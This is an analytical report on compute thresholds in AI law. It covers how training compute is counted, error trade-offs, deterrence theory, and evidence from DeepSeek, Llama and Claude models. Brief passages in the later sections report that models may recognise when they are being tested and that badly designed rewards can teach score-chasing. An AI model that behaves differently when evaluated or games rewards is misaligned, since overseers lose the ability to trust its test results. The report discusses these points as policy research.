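# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: whom they cover, what they deter and who can revise them

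## What a threshold rule does and how it can go wrong

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used this number to decide which models fall under special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and laws in some US states apply to developers of models above 10^26, ten times as many. A model can exceed either threshold without having harmed anyone and without any evidence that it could. Lawmakers are using training compute as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the danger they worry about.

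Thresholds are also common outside AI. US federal law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping duties, and it puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group set up by California's governor, gives both examples. It defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" in which a regulator compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This definition fits AI law well enough but is too narrow for US drug law, where exceeding a certain weight brings a longer prison sentence. To cover both, a threshold can be defined as a value of the proxy above which a rule applies, whatever that rule requires.

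### Counting training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the count to the distance a car has travelled. Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the number of operations it performs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

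Outsiders seldom know how many chips a developer used or for how long. They can more often find out how large the model is and how much text went into its training, and for language models a rule of thumb turns those two numbers into an estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up its training text. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For a "sparse" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, only the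 parameters in use are counted.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the EU threshold but only a little over a third of the US state one, so the model would subject its developer to the special EU duties but not to the state laws. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists it among the models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. On A100 chips running at their rated speed, the training would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19 weeks on 10,000 chips. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach that speed.

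Estimates like this are good enough to show whether most models are above or below a threshold. For models close to it, the answer depends on which compute is counted, and there was no standard method when Heim and Koessler wrote. They would count only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. They found that later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. A recital of the EU Act includes all compute used to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 14 per cent more for fine-tuning, the model would be under the threshold if only pre-training counted, but over it, at 1.08 × 10^25, if fine-tuning counted too. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning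 after pre-training, so the choice matters more than it did in 2024.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold on a proxy can go wrong through over-inclusion, which means covering cases that do not pose the harm the rule is aimed at, or under-inclusion, which means missing cases that do. An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose there are 200 models and we know which 10 are dangerous. Of the 200, 120 used less than 10^24 FLOP, and one of these is dangerous (perhaps a specialised model for designing molecules). Another 50 used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and two of these are dangerous. Another 24 used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and four of these are dangerous. The remaining six used more than 10^26 FLOP, and three of these are dangerous.

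| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered (over-inclusion) | Dangerous models missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every model covered) | 200 | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 9 | 71 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Compute is a decent proxy for danger in this population, where half the models above 10^26 are dangerous, compared with fewer than one in a hundred below 10^24. But moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 exempts 20 harmless models and four dangerous ones. Only a proxy that ranked dangerous models above harmless ones more consistently could reduce both errors together.

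Critics and defenders of the same threshold can cite very different percentages, both of them correct. Defenders can point out that at 10^25 the rule covers 23 of the 190 harmless models, or 12 per cent, which sounds precise. Critics can reply that those 23 make up 77 per cent of the 30 models covered, so the rule seems to burden mostly harmless models. The percentages differ because dangerous models are rare, and the gap would remain even with a considerably better proxy.

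The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let the harm from covering a harmless model be 1 and the harm from missing a dangerous one be c. The total harm is then 71 + c at 10^24, 23 + 3c at 10^25, and 3 + 7c at 10^26. If missing a dangerous model is less than 5 times as bad as covering a harmless one, the highest threshold does best. Between 5 and 24 times, 10^25 does best, and between 24 and 119 times, 10^24 does. Above 119 times, the regulator should drop the threshold and cover every model. Two people who agree on every fact in the table may therefore still want thresholds a hundred times apart. In practice, no one can fill in such a table, because nobody knows beforehand which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler write that, with so much uncertainty about the risk at each level of compute, a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive.

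A fixed threshold's errors also change over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 10^25 about thirty months later, and dangerous models start to appear below a threshold that once covered them. Meanwhile, Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, which would bring the compute used to train a typical large model from a tenth of a threshold to the threshold itself in twenty months. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and a few years later more than 200 had. If many of the newly covered models are harmless, a fixed threshold can become both more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive.

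### Why lawmakers accept the errors

Every rule is a generalisation. A legislature that wants mature people to vote picks a feature that usually goes with maturity, such as being 18 or over, and the rule applies even to people whose age is a poor guide to their maturity. It excludes some well-informed sixteen-year-olds and admits some careless adults. An official who could set the age limit aside whenever it failed to track maturity would be judging each person's maturity instead of applying the rule, which would leave room for favouritism and dispute. Any rule simple enough to follow will be somewhat over- and under-inclusive.

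The alternative to a rule is what lawyers call a standard. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. An AI law could likewise drop the compute threshold and require reasonable care of anyone who develops a dangerous model. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the choice as an economic trade-off. A precise law takes more effort to draw up and fits some cases badly, but it leads to fewer disputes and lets people see in advance what it requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Because a standard has to be interpreted every time someone wonders whether it applies, and a rule is written only once, rules have the advantage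 where the same question arises often.

Kaplow also separated this question from how simple or complex a law is. A rule can be subtle, though people who object to over-inclusion tend to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. For example, a US executive order of 2023 set one compute threshold for general-purpose models and a much lower one for models of biological sequences. The errors in the table are therefore evidence against using a single threshold, and only indirectly against using thresholds at all.

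The arguments from frequency and advance notice both carry over to AI, the second more strongly. Perhaps only a dozen or two developers worldwide train models at the frontier, and a regulator could look at each of them individually without great expense. But it would first have to find them among the thousands of smaller models that appear each year, and a rule that is inexpensive to apply helps with this sorting. The argument from advance notice is stronger because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for it. Test results for dangerous abilities exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. A duty to secure a model during training, or to keep records of the training data, cannot sensibly depend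 on a figure that arrives months later.

The same paper sorts the possible proxies by what they describe: the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (which includes compute), the model itself (such as its score on a test of hacking skill) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). It recommends starting from the purpose of the law. A law against misuse of dangerous abilities would ideally use tests of those abilities, and a law about large-scale disruption would use a measure of impact. The next considerations are whether the quantity is practical to measure and whether an outsider can check it. Compute does well on both, partly because the companies that rent out computing power can verify its use. But it is less closely tied to the harm, a trade-off that lawmakers have roughly accepted.

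### How sanctions deter

Covering the right cases is half of what a threshold rule has to do. The other half is changing what people do, and here the basic theory comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. If the offence brings a gain Y, and the offender faces a fine f with probability p, the expected benefit is

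EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the person puts on an amount of money. A larger fine or a higher chance of conviction lowers the result, and offences should fall. For someone indifferent to risk the formula reduces to a comparison of the gain with p × f, the expected sanction. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a reprint of an article from 1970, gives the simplest case: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. It will stop a person who stands to gain $80 and will not stop one who stands to gain $150.

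Doubling the fine and doubling the chance of conviction both raise the expected sanction to $200, but they may not deter equally. People with experience of the courts commonly hold that certainty matters more than severity, and Becker cited early estimates for seven felonies in US states that mostly agreed. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk to some degree, and so give less weight to a large but unlikely punishment. For AI law, the size of the maximum fine may therefore matter less than how likely the regulator is to learn of a breach, which is another reason to use a quantity that outsiders can check.

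Raising a fine costs less than hiring inspectors, but making every punishment enormous would remove marginal deterrence. Stigler used this term for the extra reason that a scale of penalties gives someone not to do something worse. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker has no legal reason to stop at assault. Expected penalties therefore have to keep rising with the size of the offence, so that the offender never gains by going further.

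A threshold fits this requirement poorly because it puts the whole increase in cost at one point. A developer might plan a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under a law that imposes $5 million in compliance costs above 10^25. If the last sixth of the run, which is above the threshold, would add $3 million to its profit before those costs, the developer will stop just short of the threshold. If it would add $50 million, the developer will go ahead, and once it has paid the $5 million, the law gives it no further reason to limit the run to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP rather than use five times as much. Developers that stop short produce bunching, an unusual number of cases just to one side of a threshold, which researchers look for as a sign that people respond to it.

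Bunching below the threshold need not mean the rule has failed. A developer who trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a less capable one, as Heim and Koessler point out, and that model probably poses less risk. But if the developer trains the same model and finds what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls "creative ways" to account for the compute, the developer reports less compute while the risk stays the same.

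### Sanctions for acts and sanctions for harm

The law can impose a sanction for an act itself or only once harm results. A driver who runs a stop sign gets a ticket even if no one was in the way, which is an act-based sanction. A driver who injures someone pays damages, which is a harm-based sanction. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classified enforcement methods partly by the stage at which someone intervenes. A later chapter in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) adds an earlier stage, outright prevention, as when a city fences off its reservoir, and works through a numerical example.

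Suppose a person can do something that brings him a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off if he refrained. If he is sanctioned only when the harm occurs, he cannot pay more than he owns, so with assets of 300 he faces an expected sanction of only 30 and goes ahead. He would need assets of at least 500 to be deterred. If the state instead fines him 100 every time he commits the act, assets of 50 are enough to deter him. In general, if q is the probability that the act causes harm, a harm-based sanction deters him only if his assets are at least 1/q times the benefit. An act-based sanction that is always imposed requires assets equal only to the benefit, so the gap between the two widens as the harm becomes less likely.

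AI developers are rich, but the harms that frontier laws address are rare and very large. If a precaution costs $100 million and guards against a disaster with a probability of one in a thousand, the threat of liability makes the precaution worthwhile only for a developer with at least $100 billion to lose. A fine of slightly more than $100 million, if it were sure to be imposed, would deter a far smaller firm from skipping the precaution. Shavell argues that fire safety, food and nuclear plants are regulated because the possible damage exceeds what the responsible party owns and the cause may be hard to trace afterwards.

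*The Scope of Punishment*, by Garoupa and Obidzinski, shows that in a simple model where offenders are indifferent to risk, act-based and harm-based sanctions deter equally well, but act-based sanctions punish more people. With Shavell's numbers, a fine of 1,000 on the one person in ten who causes harm and a fine of 100 on all ten create the same expected sanction, but the second gives the state ten cases to handle instead of one. Shavell guesses that penalising every careless act that might cause an accident would mean at least a thousand times as many cases as the courts now hear.

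The state must also know which acts to penalise. Shavell argues that when private parties understand the danger better than the state does, the state should lean towards waiting for harm, because harm is evidence that the act was dangerous. When the state regulates acts anyway, it tends to choose ones that are clearly worth regulating and easy to check. For example, fire codes require hotels to install sprinklers but do not usually limit how much wood they may keep in the basement.

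The potential damage from frontier AI is a reason to act early, while developers' better knowledge of their own models is a reason to act late. Training compute is easy to check, like the sprinkler, but differs from it in that training a large model is not in itself a wrong, and most people who want AI law would not say that it is. That may be why the main AI laws impose duties on the developer of a large model and leave the training itself lawful.

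### What a threshold might deter

A threshold rule might deter people in at least three ways: from causing harm, from crossing the threshold, or from breaking the duties that apply above it. Each needs different evidence. Fewer or milder incidents than would have occurred without the law would show that it deters harm, though catastrophes are so rare that a few quiet years prove little. An unusual cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest that the rule deters crossing. Evidence on the duties would include whether developers above the threshold test their models and report incidents, and how often regulators catch those who do not.

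A threshold rule can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Developers might comply with every duty that applies above 10^26 FLOP while a model trained with 10^25 FLOP causes the harm. Or they might keep their models just below the threshold, so that the law changes their behaviour considerably but the regulator learns less than it would have without the law. Whether this avoidance counts for or against a threshold depends on what the threshold is for.

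Some thresholds are filters that select who must test, report or face further examination, and are not meant to discourage anyone from crossing them. Others are penalty triggers, where crossing the threshold itself brings or increases a punishment. AI specialists mostly want compute thresholds to serve as filters. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, if lawmakers use compute thresholds at all, they may work best as a cheap first screen. Heim and Koessler want them to help regulators see possible risks and to make companies invest in understanding those risks. They think closer tests of the model should determine which precautions a developer must ultimately take, though a law may impose some at the threshold if it lets the developer drop any that prove unnecessary.

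In the invented table, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers 23 harmless models. If the rule is a filter, the next step can clear them, and the mistake results in 23 unnecessary rounds of tests and paperwork. If it is a penalty trigger, it punishes 23 developers for no purpose. Covering a harmless model does much less harm under a filter, so c, the relative harm of missing a dangerous one, is higher, and the best threshold is lower. But a filter still misses the three dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody tests them. To cover those, the law needs another mechanism, such as the European Commission's power under the EU Act to designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

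In practice the distinction is one of degree. A filter that triggers expensive duties feels like a penalty to a small developer, and it can cause the same bunching below the threshold. Calling a threshold a filter also doesn't help much if the regulator never takes the second step.

### Fixed and revisable thresholds

This report also distinguishes fixed thresholds, which only a legislature can change, from revisable ones, which a regulator can change under its existing powers. Compute and algorithms change so fast that the case for revising thresholds seems very strong, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. More efficient algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computing brings smaller firms over the threshold, and experience may show that the models just above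 it are safe, which are reasons to raise it. Bommasani and colleagues add that a regulator may need to replace the metric as well as update the number. Changing the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would be of little use if compute were no longer a good indicator of danger.

Part of a rule's value is that people can plan around it, and revision reduces that value. A developer deciding on next year's training run gets little guidance from a threshold that may change before the run ends. A regulator with the power to revise the threshold may also leave it unchanged, through caution or lack of staff, or change it under pressure from the firms it regulates.

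Both filters and penalty triggers can be fixed in statute or left open to revision by an agency or commission. The EU's 10^25 threshold is mainly a filter, and the Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law under powers the law itself grants. The state laws also use their threshold, 10^26, as a filter, but they write it into statute. The drug weights that bring mandatory minimum sentences are clear penalty triggers, and Congress fixed them. The federal Sentencing Guidelines also tie punishment to drug weight, but a commission regularly amends them. The US limits on exported chips fall somewhere between filter and penalty, since a chip above the line needs a licence that the government may refuse. An agency sets those limits.

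## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

A compute threshold can work only as well as training compute predicts which models are more dangerous. Lawmakers can fix a badly chosen threshold by raising or lowering it if compute predicts danger well, but no threshold will work well if small models are often more dangerous than large ones.

Nobody has a list of models ranked by danger, so researchers test how well training compute predicts capability, meaning how well a model solves problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Capability is also only a proxy for danger. A model that can find security flaws can do more damage than one that cannot, but the damage also depends on who has access to the model, what its developer has trained it to refuse and how it behaves when unmonitored. Researchers can therefore use capability comparisons to show that compute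 ranks models badly, but not to establish that a particular model is dangerous.

### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute to identify dangerous models has three steps. First, as developers use more compute to train a model, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws. Second, a model with a lower loss tends to be better at useful tasks. Third, a more capable model can do more harm, whether because someone misuses it, because it pursues aims its developer did not intend, or because more people are relying on it when it fails.

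The link from compute to loss is the firmest of these steps and has held up well across model families. The link from loss to task performance is rougher, because on some tests models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, and then they improve quickly. The link from capability to harm is largely a matter of judgement. Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argued that nothing else a regulator could measure so early did better. Compute also costs money, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler thought better algorithms would probably weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

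The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, published the main case against thresholds the same year, and the laboratory repeated it in a shorter paper for policymakers. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore any gains from how people use a model after training. She added that very few models then in use exceeded the thresholds, so the rules addressed possible future dangers but not present ones. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant challenges but had misjudged the thresholds' purpose, since the laws mostly used them as filters.

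Both sides accepted that algorithms improve and that a fixed threshold goes out of date. They disagreed about how fast this happens and whether a model far below a threshold could match the models above it. In mid-2024 there was little evidence about the frontier either way.

### DeepSeek and Llama

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a sparse model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US state threshold. Five months earlier Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which it reported training with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. Most of the scores in this table come from DeepSeek's technical reports on V3 and on R1, a model it built from V3 and released in January 2025.

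| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 88.6% | 51.1% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | 59.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 3.5 × 10^24 | 90.8% | 71.5% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek later reported that this stage took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for V3. R1 scored 80 per cent on a US mathematics competition for secondary-school students, up from V3's 39 per cent and level with OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then available.

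DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and its compute figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, but including that work would not close the gap in compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers Llama but not V3. The rule is under-inclusive if V3 is dangerous. If V3 is harmless, then Llama presumably is too, since it does no better on these tests and much worse on two of them, and the rule is over-inclusive. The threshold therefore misclassifies at least one of the two models, unless Llama is dangerous in some way that these scores do not reflect. Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold that covers V3 also covers Llama.

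In the threshold's defence, Llama was the strongest model that anyone could download in July 2024, and a regulator who could not foresee V3 had good reason to examine it. The threshold became over-inclusive later. By March 2025 Google had released Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model that can run on a single chip. It was trained on 14 trillion tokens (about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP), and in blind comparisons people preferred its answers to Llama's. Once models of this kind were common, there was little reason to treat Llama as a special risk, but its training compute had not changed.

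It is harder to say whether DeepSeek's models were dangerous. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in the company's tests of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons, though he did not consider it dangerous yet. A threshold of 10^25 therefore missed a model that was close to the frontier and had weak safeguards, but there is no good evidence that it missed one capable of causing a catastrophe.

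### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

DeepSeek was catching up with companies that had already shown what was possible, and following usually takes less compute than leading. Evidence that the thresholds may also miss the leaders came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also warned that a rule relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, citing an incident involving Hugging Face that had fallen outside the rules.

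Outsiders had expected much larger totals. Forecasters often start from the size of a company's computing cluster. A cluster equivalent to 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 10^27 operations in about four months. Calculations like this produced estimates approaching 10^27 operations for the leading models of late 2025. But they assume that a company uses most of its chips for a single training run for months, when it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

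McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. "Most" is also compatible with the strongest models being above the threshold. Replying to backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the user Vladimir Nesov thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The post relays a later clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes training after the first long run. If so, Anthropic is not getting under 10^26 merely by leaving out reinforcement learning.

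The clarification leaves unclear whether, when a company uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, the compute spent on that writing counts towards the smaller model's total. The EU Act's recital on cumulative compute does count synthetic data generation, so the same Claude model could have a noticeably higher total under the Act than in Anthropic's own records.

There are reasons both to trust the disclosure and to be wary of it. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure helps competitors. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, as its draft bill proposes, and he expected that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted a month earlier that the company was preparing to sell shares to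 the public. Investors like to hear that a firm gets more from its chips than others do. Outsiders cannot determine how far to trust the disclosure without totals for individual models.

If the statement is right, 10^26 FLOP is too high a threshold for a rule meant to cover the frontier, but that is much easier to fix than the problem Llama and V3 present. If Nesov's guess is also right, compute still ranks Anthropic's models reasonably well, with the strongest at the top, and a threshold of 10^25 would cover many that 10^26 misses. Compute seems to rank models from different companies less well. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 would be more capable than Grok 4 with at most a fifth of the compute.

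### Why the same compute now goes further

Better algorithms are the oldest reason. Changes to a model's design, data or training method let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute language models needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, compared with nine months for image classifiers. Small experiments suggest that progress can be even faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That 33-fold gain in roughly two years means training speed doubled about every five months. But some of the improvements make the chips work faster without reducing the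 number of operations, so the saving in FLOP is smaller. Techniques that help a tiny model may also do little for a large one.

The rate of algorithmic improvement is harder to measure at the frontier because companies add compute and improve their algorithms at the same time. Epoch AI separates the two effects statistically, by comparing the capabilities of leading models with the compute used to train them. The result depends on accurate compute figures. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute used to train Claude, some of the progress they attributed to extra compute came from better algorithms, and the true rate of algorithmic improvement is higher than they thought.

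Two recent findings suggest that overall progress has sped up, though neither isolates the contribution of algorithms. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's published figures for its own models and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. METR, the non-profit research group that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, also reviewed internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Anthropic redacted the details of what was driving the change.

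Reinforcement learning weakens the link between training compute and capability in a different way, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning has a different effect from a FLOP of pre-training. R1 gained 40 percentage points on a mathematics competition with about 5 per cent more chip-hours. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The figures come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

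| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 started from almost the same pre-training, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, had the best pre-training of the four but scored 12 points below o3. OpenAI has not published compute totals for these models, but a regulator who counted only pre-training compute would very probably have ranked GPT-4.5 highest.

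This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. One of their reasons was that later training used too little compute to change the total much. That was roughly true of R1, but the count was misleading because the small addition brought most of the gain in reasoning. They also argued, more convincingly, that scaling laws describe pre-training and give no basis for adding other kinds of compute to it. A single total treats two unlike quantities as the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and notes that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with a causal link but does not prove one.

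Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The student gains some of the benefit of the teacher's training, but a count of the student's compute leaves out the teacher's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of how much this helps Chinese developers. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. If 13 months corresponds to a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, then 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, so distillation helps these developers as much as a fourfold increase in compute. The institute had little evidence, and other estimates vary widely.

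A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses when answering. It can reason at length first, or produce many answers and select the best. Developers can also add software that gives it tools and a memory. None of this adds to training compute, and Ansari found that the EU Act, the 2023 US order and the British approach all omit computation at the time of use. He suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that uses a lot of computation for each answer, though these figures are an illustration, not a measurement. The extra computation costs money every time, so a model that is harmless in most people's hands may be dangerous in the hands of a well-funded group, and no figure from the training run could show the difference.

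These effects overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Llama used over eleven times as much compute as V3. Even with errors of around this size, compute can still be used to rule out some models. A model trained with a thousandth of the compute of its leading contemporaries is very unlikely to match them, and most of the thousands of models that appear each year use that little. Compute alone is a poor guide near the threshold, where the rule has to separate models whose compute differs by a factor of three or five.

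### Other measures

Capability tests come closer than training compute to measuring what lawmakers care about. Heim and Koessler agreed that they were a better proxy for risk, but thought they came too late to be a first filter. Tests also go out of date. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki observes that GPT-4 had more or less exhausted the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make good results harder to trust.

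A capability score also leaves out how a model behaves. Anthropic gives its models an automated score for misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better. IT之家 lists 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the score improves with the size of the pre-trained model. If these scores are taken at face value, the models with more compute are more capable and better behaved, and whether they are more dangerous overall depends on whether the greater capability outweighs the better behaviour. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also more aware of being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

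Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach the same ability, each operation counts double. This would correct for the algorithmic progress that makes a fixed threshold obsolete. But someone would have to measure the efficiency of methods that companies keep secret, and a developer could no longer tell from its chip budget alone whether it was over the threshold.

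A threshold based on revenue or research spending depends on the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in 2025 and gave the example of a law covering firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule would cover Anthropic whether its latest model took 10^25 FLOP or 10^27, and accountants already know how to check spending. It would also cover a rich company whose models are all harmless, and it could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than research spending, because a company can build a powerful model long before it sells anything.

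Perplexity is the newest proposal. It measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training, and developers usually report its logarithm, which is the loss after pre-training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.99 means that the geometric average of p is about 37 per cent. Pachocki reports 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 (about 40 per cent) for GPT-4. At 0.76 (47 per cent), OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He expects further surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50 per cent). He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they have become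 better at understanding and monitoring AI.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute as a proxy is that it reflects better pre-training algorithms, since a more efficient method produces a lower loss. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning or computation at the time of use, as Pachocki concedes, and this is a large omission. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two are almost three years apart, and OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time.

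Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected to the limit. Faisal quotes him as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also expects companies to find ways to improve the loss figure without improving what it stands for. A limit on pre-training alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unwanted goals. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), highlights another problem raised by Anthropic, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

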